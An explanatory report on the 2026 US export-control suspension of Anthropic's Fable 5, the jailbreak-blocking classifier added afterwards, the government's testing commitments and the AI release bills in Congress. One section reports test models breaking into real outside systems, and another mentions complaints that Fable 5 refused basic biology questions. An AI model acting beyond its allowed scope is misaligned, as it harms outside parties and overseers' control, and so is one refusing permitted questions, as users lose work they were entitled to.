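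In the shutdown, some subscribers also lost the last ten days of a promotional offer that included Fable 5 in several paid plans at no extra cost through June 22. When the model returned, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans use up to half of their weekly limits on it through July 7, after which they would have to buy credits. It later extended that deadline to July 12, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

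### The improved classifier

Anthropic's main technical change was a new safety classifier trained to recognize and block the behavior in Amazon's report. As before, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

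The 99% figure comes from Anthropic, which did not describe the test behind it. The figure also applies to only one technique, and a different way of disguising the same request might work more often.

Even a 1% failure rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But the attempts would not be independent, since a classifier that catches a prompt once will probably catch it again. A long run of blocked requests would also appear in the data that Anthropic keeps for 30 days.

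The fallback to Opus 4.8 limits what the new classifier achieves. Opus 4.8 had matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's own tests, so a blocked user might still get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it. The classifier matters more for difficult code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not publish a rate, but even a low one could be annoying. If a programmer's AI agent sends 500 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one extra request in every 500, a weaker model will take over part of the work about once a day.

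*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and would not answer basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's description of the new classifier. The biology complaints probably had another cause, because the new classifier targeted cybersecurity and Fable 5 had been passing most biology requests to Opus 4.8 since its launch.

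Anthropic reported that CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong, which seems to conflict with the US official's claim that CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes. Both statements could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but the first changes did not reliably stop Amazon's technique. CAISI has not published its own account.

### What did Anthropic promise?

In its June 30 announcement, Anthropic set out four commitments in more detail than Lutnick's three undertakings. It said the four commitments reflected both existing work and new proposals.

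| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | What was new | Related undertaking in Lutnick's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Let government partners test important models and their safeguards before broad release | Wider access, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers | Cooperate on protocols for current and future models |
| Information sharing | Tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | Joining a clearinghouse for software flaws under the June 2 executive order | Report malicious activity |
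| Joint research | Provide dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power | A larger scale, though Anthropic gave no amounts | None that the press has reported |
| Industry standard | Help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all leading developers | A shared scale for rating jailbreaks | Cooperate on protocols and standards |

The early-access commitment is the most important for future releases, but US agencies were already testing Anthropic's models before release. Anthropic did not promise a minimum testing period or agree to wait for the government's approval. The commitment also covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not say who decides which models qualify.

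Anthropic promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, but this might not have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic regarded Amazon's finding as minor, so it could have kept the promise and still left officials to learn of the finding from Amazon. The planned severity scale might help if both sides accept its scores. Anthropic also promised to share its misuse reports with the government before publishing them, and to set up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

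The undertaking on malicious activity may be broader in Lutnick's version than in Anthropic's. In press summaries, Lutnick's version covers "any" malicious activity, while Anthropic wrote of significant misuse patterns. The difference could matter a good deal, because a company with hundreds of millions of users presumably sees attempts at misuse every day. Settling which version is accurate would require the detailed terms, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes as undisclosed.

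None of the commitments appears to be part of a published contract or regulation. Lutnick can enforce the commitments in his letter by threatening to restore the license requirement. He reserved the right to restore it "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic could therefore keep every commitment and still lose the right to serve foreign customers if officials decided that circumstances had changed.

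Spencer Fane objects that the letter sets no criteria for restoring the controls and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. The passage it quotes from the letter supports the criticism. A new license requirement would rest on the same disputed reading of export law as the old one. Anthropic could argue this in court, but that would give it little immediate protection if a new letter arrived.

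Lutnick made no promises to customers either. Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day suspension is longer than the outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but may be too short to justify ending a contract. It advises companies to write contract terms that cover such a suspension and to require AI suppliers to tell them promptly about any export control action.

### When did Mythos 5 reach foreign partners?

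After June 30, the June 12 order no longer prevented Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to a foreign hospital or government agency. But Anthropic at first restored access only for US organizations the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*.

The first clearly documented foreign recipient after the order is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 on September 10 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Some other partners may have received the model earlier without an announcement.

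Meanwhile, Anthropic had announced on August 21 that business customers on its Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5 indirectly through Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code for flaws. The tool rates each flaw's severity and suggests repairs, and a person must approve each repair. Customers cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) mentions no restriction by country, so foreign companies may have benefited from Mythos 5 before ENISA could test it.

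The government kept some influence over who got direct access to Mythos 5 after it gave up formal control. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was expanding Project Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government" and focusing on organizations that protect critically important infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

This is also the best evidence that Anthropic has continued to cooperate as it promised. The company has published its draft scale for rating jailbreaks too. The other commitments are harder to check because Anthropic set no public targets for computing power, staff or testing time. Commerce does not appear to have restored the controls or accused Anthropic of breaking its promises.

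Anthropic's June commitments concerned US agencies, though the company had hoped they might offer the beginnings of a template for global coordination. Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The decision did not break the June commitments, but people familiar with the matter said it caused concern in the British government.

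### A repair, a retreat or a concession?

The administration presented the outcome as the solution to a security problem. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that officials had acted diligently to protect American security in just two weeks. The new classifier supports this account, as does the claim that government testers sent Anthropic back to do more work. Anthropic probably would not have made Fable 5 more restrictive so quickly without the order, because it considered the original flaw minor and knew the change would annoy programmers.

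But the fix was small compared with the measures the government had used to obtain it. It blocked one technique for getting results that weaker models could also produce.

Chatham House instead called the decision a U-turn and part of a volatile approach to AI policy. Officials had reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but they accepted less. The government also let foreigners use Fable 5 again without new identity checks. By then it faced a lawsuit, complaints from allies and an open letter from security experts. The published accounts do not show which of these pressures, if any, changed officials' minds. Testing also went on for two more weeks after the talks reached an impasse, which would not have been necessary if the government had retreated purely to save face.

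*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the commitments as something Anthropic gave in exchange for the end of the controls. This is probably the best description of the settlement, but Anthropic gave up fairly little. It had welcomed the voluntary testing framework in the June 2 executive order and had called for mandatory outside testing before the dispute began. It had more reason to resist Lutnick's power to restore the controls and the government's continuing role in choosing who could use Mythos 5.

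The way Anthropic had to negotiate was a bigger concession than the promises it made. It had asked for a transparent process set out in law, but instead negotiated privately while its best product was offline. The US official told Axios that the company eventually understood it had to be "on the same side as the government" to succeed. Anthropic called the resolution constructive, but in the same announcement again asked for binding rules that would apply equally to every leading developer.

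## Did the order change how the United States controls AI releases?

The order seems to have made it much harder for an AI company to refuse government testing, though it did not lead to a new law. Two weeks after Lutnick sent his letter, OpenAI held back a new model at the administration's request. By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

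### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick let some organizations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI announced that it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. At first, only about 20 customers could use it, all approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer.

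NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) says regulators reportedly considered the model about as capable as Anthropic's restricted ones. This is consistent with what an official told Axios earlier in June, that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. OpenAI, however, said the model, Sol, was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged that Sol could pose unforeseen risks, especially if combined with other tools.

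The restricted period lasted 13 days. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer officials' questions, much as Anthropic had, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI відкриває доступ до GPT-5.6 після погодження з урядом США* (2026), citing Axios. On July 9 OpenAI released Sol to the public along with two smaller models. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls Sol the first advanced US model cleared for release through a government access process.

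The request to OpenAI worked better for the government than the order had. OpenAI had not yet launched the model, so no customer lost a product they were using. Officials approved customers by name, which avoided the problem of checking nationality. Because OpenAI had agreed to the request, officials also did not need to argue that using a model counts as exporting it, and a court would have had little to review.

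OpenAI complied but said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". It argued that keeping advanced tools away from defenders left critical infrastructure more vulnerable. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models, with no law, process or oversight.

### A threat behind a voluntary process

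It is not publicly known whether Commerce has sent another AI developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. BIS sends such letters privately, and the June letter became public because Anthropic announced it. Commerce's November regulation concerns remote access to computing power and would not apply to a foreign customer who only asks a model questions.

The power can influence companies even if Commerce never uses it again. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June 2 executive order. The executive order had described taking part as voluntary, but after Kessler's remark, a company thinking of declining had to consider that it might receive a similar letter.

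This is the clearest evidence that the order changed how the government controls releases, because it comes from the official in charge of export controls. But the order probably sped up a change that was already under way, since the administration had begun to take AI risks more seriously before June. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates that change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. White House adviser David Sacks also traced it to April, saying on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington and "spiked the cortisol level" by telling officials that he had created a cyber weapon.

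In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. It is less clear how that approach has worked for models released since GPT-5.6.

### The summer's break-ins

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their models during tests.

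The June order would not have helped prevent the summer incidents. It restricted who could use two released models, but in those incidents models did the damage while their own developers were testing them. Preventing such incidents requires supervision inside the companies, including before a release.

The White House has since pursued that kind of supervision through an agreement with the companies. On December 3, the heads of its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the agreement, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews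 are in January.

### The response in Congress

CyberScoop reported on June 16 that some members of Congress criticized the order and others said they needed more information.

Two days later, Democratic Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick. They were concerned that the order could set a significant precedent for regulating advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Liccardo's office. In the letter, they questioned the order's legal basis and asked whether Commerce had sent, or intended to send, equivalent letters to other developers. If the department meant to apply the control generally, they asked whether it would write a rule, with public comment, and by when. They requested an answer by June 26 and offered to hold a classified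 meeting if necessary.

It is not clear whether Lutnick replied in writing. Kessler answered some of the legal questions at the July hearing, where members of both parties pressed him about general rules. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement.

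On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Franklin among the co-sponsors (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Two of the four members who had questioned Lutnick five weeks earlier were therefore backing a federal framework. But the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, and work on a draft that long presumably began before June 12.

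That draft had drawn criticism over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping. The July version of FRONTIER was narrower. According to FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for advanced models, but generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

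Congress made little progress in the following months. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three Senate efforts in mid-September: Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Senators said none was advancing. In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

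By then, outside groups were citing the summer's break-ins as the reason to act. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), organizations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They did not mention the June order.

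### Who should be able to block a release?

Anthropic had asked for the government to have this power before the government used it against the company. Days before Lutnick's letter in June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein doubts that Amodei had anything like the June order in mind, and calls it a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch advanced models on and off as national security assets.

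In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains how the government would block a model under it:

1. Commerce asks a federal court for an order and makes a detailed case that the model is dangerous.
2. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who assessed the model.
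3. The court considers the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The June order went through none of these steps. Hashim concludes that the draft clearly comes from a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and now trying to protect itself. He is presumably referring to the Pentagon dispute as well as the June order.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available, though the court could consider every customer who would lose access. Critics also disliked the draft's audit system. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

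Hashim thinks the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. At the federal level, the comparison depends on how much legal power Commerce has now. If courts would uphold another letter like Lutnick's, the draft would greatly restrict Commerce by requiring it to persuade a judge first. If they would strike one down, the draft would give Commerce legal authority it now lacks to block models.

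After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company would revise the preemption language and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and government control over the pace of development. For the speed limit, he proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. Amodei's proposals cover much more than the June dispute, which was only about a model already on sale.

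The best argument for leaving such decisions to officials is that they can act quickly. If the flaw in Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers might have used it while Commerce was still preparing a court case. Legislation takes even longer. In his June essay, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

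But officials can act quickly while still acting openly and according to standards. Congress could let the Commerce Secretary stop a model at once, but require the Secretary to explain the decision and submit it to outside review within days.

Another objection is that licensing would favor the largest companies. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Following complicated rules takes a larger share of a small developer's budget, and a large developer can more easily spend years helping officials write them. The objection is weaker if a law requires licenses only for the few companies with the most advanced models, because it then puts little burden on small developers.

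The informal process also favors large companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both sent technical staff to Washington to get their models cleared. A small developer would find it harder to spare the staff and would have no published rule to rely on.

### The three bills

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is a revised version of the July bill. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

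| | June 12 order | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A new regulator in Commerce | A new regulator in Commerce | A new regulator in Commerce, with the Secretary able to block a release |
| On what evidence | A military-intelligence risk that the letter barely explained | Assessments by independent organizations | Assessments by independent organizations | Tests by government evaluators inside the companies |
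| What a developer must do | Get a license before any export | Undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Get approval before release | Meet safety standards set by the government |

If the MONITOR Act had been in force when Anthropic was preparing Fable 5, the company would have needed formal approval before launching it on June 9, so nobody could have argued later about whether the government had agreed to the launch. But the regulator might well have approved the model, because no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's discovery would then have raised the question of whether to withdraw the approval, so a licensing system also needs a procedure for withdrawal.

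Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already have been working inside Anthropic and could have tried Amazon's technique on harder software that same week. The Secretary could also have halted the model directly, without using a rule about foreigners to shut it down for everyone. But an emergency halt could still rest on evidence as thin as the evidence for the June order.

The FRONTIER Act would have had an independent organization assess the risk. But without a binding standard, Anthropic and the government could have accepted the same test results and still disagreed about whether the model was too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's draft would have sent that disagreement to a judge. Commerce would probably have struggled to win on the published evidence, because weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers had shown.

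Hashim and colleagues do not describe how a developer could appeal under any of the three bills. The statute behind the June order exempts most export-control decisions from the general law that companies use to challenge federal agencies. If Congress copied that exemption into a new AI law, a developer might get clearer standards but have little chance of enforcing them.

Commerce might also keep its existing powers. Hashim and colleagues do not report that any of the bills would limit "is informed" letters. Unless Congress limits these letters, a company could pass every evaluation and still receive one like the one Anthropic received in June.

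The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials would lack much of the testing system meant to help them decide when to use those powers. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, which neither the order nor the other two bills addressed.

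The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, but Trahan is still talking to him. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Parekh, which should make hearings and votes easier to arrange. To enact any of these bills, they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Each bill would bind an administration that can now decide such cases largely as it likes.
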